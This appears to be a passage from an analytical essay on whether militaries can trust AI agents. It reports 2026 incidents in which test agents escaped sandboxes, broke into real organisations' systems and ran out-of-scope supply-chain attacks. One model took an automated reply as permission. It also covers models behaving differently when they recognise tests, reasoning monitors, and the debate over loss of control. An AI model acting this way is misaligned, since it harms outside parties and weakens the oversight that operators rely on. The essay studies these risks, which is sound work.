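The agents ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. The company later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make the agents more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. If so, July's rates would not apply to ChatGPT. But this is OpenAI's own measurement, and even a hundredfold reduction can leave some failures over many runs. If 3% of runs went wrong without safeguards and 0.03% with them, a military force that made 10,000 runs would still expect three failures.

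Neither rate would describe a military agent, which would have its own instructions, tools and permissions. However, a force that wanted to use a model for cyber attacks would have to switch off the filters that block such requests, so the conditions of the July test may be closer to that use than ChatGPT's are.

People also missed chances to prevent the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. One internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not understand how serious this activity was. Staff repaired the affected service, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the tests. Agents had built a new board by 8 July.

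Army officials had made a similar mistake in 1991 with the Israeli data on Patriot's clock. OpenAI already had software that monitored agents' reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

### Anthropic's disclosure and the Security Institute's own incident

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In all four such incidents that Anthropic later assessed, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the connection live. Cyber safeguards were off, which is normal in these tests.

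Anthropic then searched its records for other incidents. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged and found nothing else as serious. An agent can break into a real company only if it has a connection to one, and many of those runs may not have had one, so the results should not be treated as a failure rate of four in 9.2 million. Anthropic has also changed its account of the causes. Its later assessment contradicts the explanation it gave in July, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. The official account of the Minab strike similarly changed between March and September.

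The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set agents to attack a simulated network and gave them live internet access so that they could download tools. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes the institute's count of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. The 8% is an average over seven models and describes none of them well, because Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and the other five models took none.

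OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were allowed to do on the open internet, and AISI accepts this as a possible cause. The incident was therefore partly a failure of instruction. But military orders also leave things out, and officers normally rely on subordinates to know that strangers are not targets.

### Comparing three models

In September AISI published a more controlled comparison, run entirely in simulation. It concerned supply-chain attacks, which insert harmful code into software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the oldest of the three models, GPT-5.5, never completed such an attack on targets outside the scope of its task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. AISI had switched off the filters that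 normally block this activity.

The smallest equal number of runs that could produce both percentages is 48 per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. If each model had 48 runs, the 95% confidence intervals are about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, so the difference is probably real. GPT-5.5's record of no attacks would be less informative because, by the rule of three, zero attacks in 48 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, nearly the same as Sol's observed rate.

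A completed attack requires both an attempt and the skill to finish it:

share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

A weak model that has completed no attacks may have tried and failed, so its record is poor evidence of restraint. If two models each attempted an attack in 30% of runs, but one succeeded in 21% of its attempts and the other in 97.3%, they would complete attacks in 6.3% and 29.2% of runs, and the difference would be due entirely to skill. Skill is unlikely to fully explain the difference between Astra and the older models, however, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in several kinds of unauthorised attack activity more often than they did.

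Clearer instructions helped only partly. After AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A military agent that asks for permission is safer only if a person with authority answers and the agent waits for that answer.

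OpenAI reports the opposite trend, with Astra staying within its authorised scope better than Sol in a simulation built on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Both results may be correct, because most programming tasks probably give an agent little reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI designed its test to look for that behaviour. As with the desert and snow images, an average over mostly ordinary tasks can hide poor results on the rare ones. OpenAI's figure is therefore more relevant to a force that wants an agent for office work, while AISI's is more relevant to cyber operations.

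### When a model recognises a test

AISI says the main limitation of its comparison is that Astra may have noticed the environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result. This would be an example of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Engineers programmed Volkswagen's diesel cars to emit less pollution in official tests than on the road, but a language model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it.

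Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI measured how often a model's reasoning mentioned a possible test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), they report that this rose from 2% to 20.6% of test cases during one experimental training run. They also found evidence that models break rules covertly less often when they recognise a test.

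A clean test supports clean use only if the model would have behaved the same way in both. In the worst case, a model always behaves well in tests it recognises, and those tests show nothing about how it will behave in service. The table applies this assumption to 300 tests without a failure:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that still count | Highest failure rate in use at the 95% level |
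|---|---|---|
| 2% | 294 | 1.0% |
| 20.6% | 238 | 1.3% |
| 50% | 150 | 2.0% |
| 95% | 15 | 18% |

The increase that Apollo and OpenAI observed would therefore do little damage to a test programme by itself. The greater concern is that models could come to recognise tests much more often, and may do so without mentioning it. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of the operators, despite measures to prevent this.

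Researchers can more easily look for signs that a model recognises a test if they can read its full reasoning. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI laboratory, and whether the models could tell such tests from real use. The researchers could read the full reasoning of the three Claude models but not of GPT-5. A defence ministry that wants to run similar checks would need to secure access to a model's full reasoning in its contracts.

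A model can also look worse than it is if it treats an exercise as a harmless game and attacks targets it would leave alone in a real operation. Treating a real situation as a simulation is more dangerous, as when Anthropic's models had instructions describing a simulation while they were connected to real companies. A force that trains and fights with the same agent would have to make sure that the agent never treats an operation as an exercise.

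### Can weaker systems teach us about stronger ones?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that lessons from weaker AI systems eventually stop being enough. They say developers can safely test their methods of control only on systems too weak to defeat them. If the methods then fail on the first system strong enough to do so, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs.

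Defenders of gradual deployment expect each generation of AI to be only somewhat more capable than the last, so each generation's failures should be early and relatively mild versions of what the next might do. Developers can then fix them while they are still able to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* makes a related case for staged deployment with live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before using Mythos Preview more widely inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use.

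If the first view is right, controls would seem sound until a model could beat them, then fail suddenly. Fixing one weakness would not stop the next model from finding another. Some events in 2026 fit this view. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment its agents escaped from, and the agents got around the early July repairs within days.

AISI also misjudged how quickly models would improve. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre then advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. However, Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2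 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error made the test easier than AISI had intended by starting the models further inside the network. The result is strong evidence that Sol's failures were a bad guide to its successors' abilities, but it is little help in predicting whether a model will stay within its orders.

On the second view, smaller failures should come before larger ones, and lessons from one model should help people find faults in the next. Both of these also happened. Agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. AISI says that information from earlier incidents was valuable in assessing Astra, and it found the problem before the model's public release. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI began stopping the test runs six days later, then restricted access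 to the model responsible and extended its monitoring. But gradual deployment works only if people act on early failures, and OpenAI did not act on them in May and June.

The incidents cannot settle the central disagreement because people stopped the agents and recovered each time. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with a system that people could not stop, and no safe experiment could show what would happen if one existed. Several further steps separate the July attack from such a system, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step on a path to catastrophe does not automatically support the rest. A few successful recoveries also do not show that the next failure will be recoverable. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack a major warning shot and possibly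 the last one.

The two sides disagree most about how abruptly new abilities appear and whether developers will notice failures in time. Gradual deployment depends on catching failures early, and developers may miss them if agents learn to falsify their records well. AISI partly agrees with both sides. It wants to expand tests based on past incidents, but it also says that finding failures no earlier model has shown is an urgent, unsolved problem.

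Armed forces that adopt agents gradually will also need time between one model and the next. OpenAI's staff first noticed warning signs in late May, more than six weeks before the attack in July, but the company still did not recognise the danger in time. The Pentagon's strategy allows 30 days from a model's release to its adoption.
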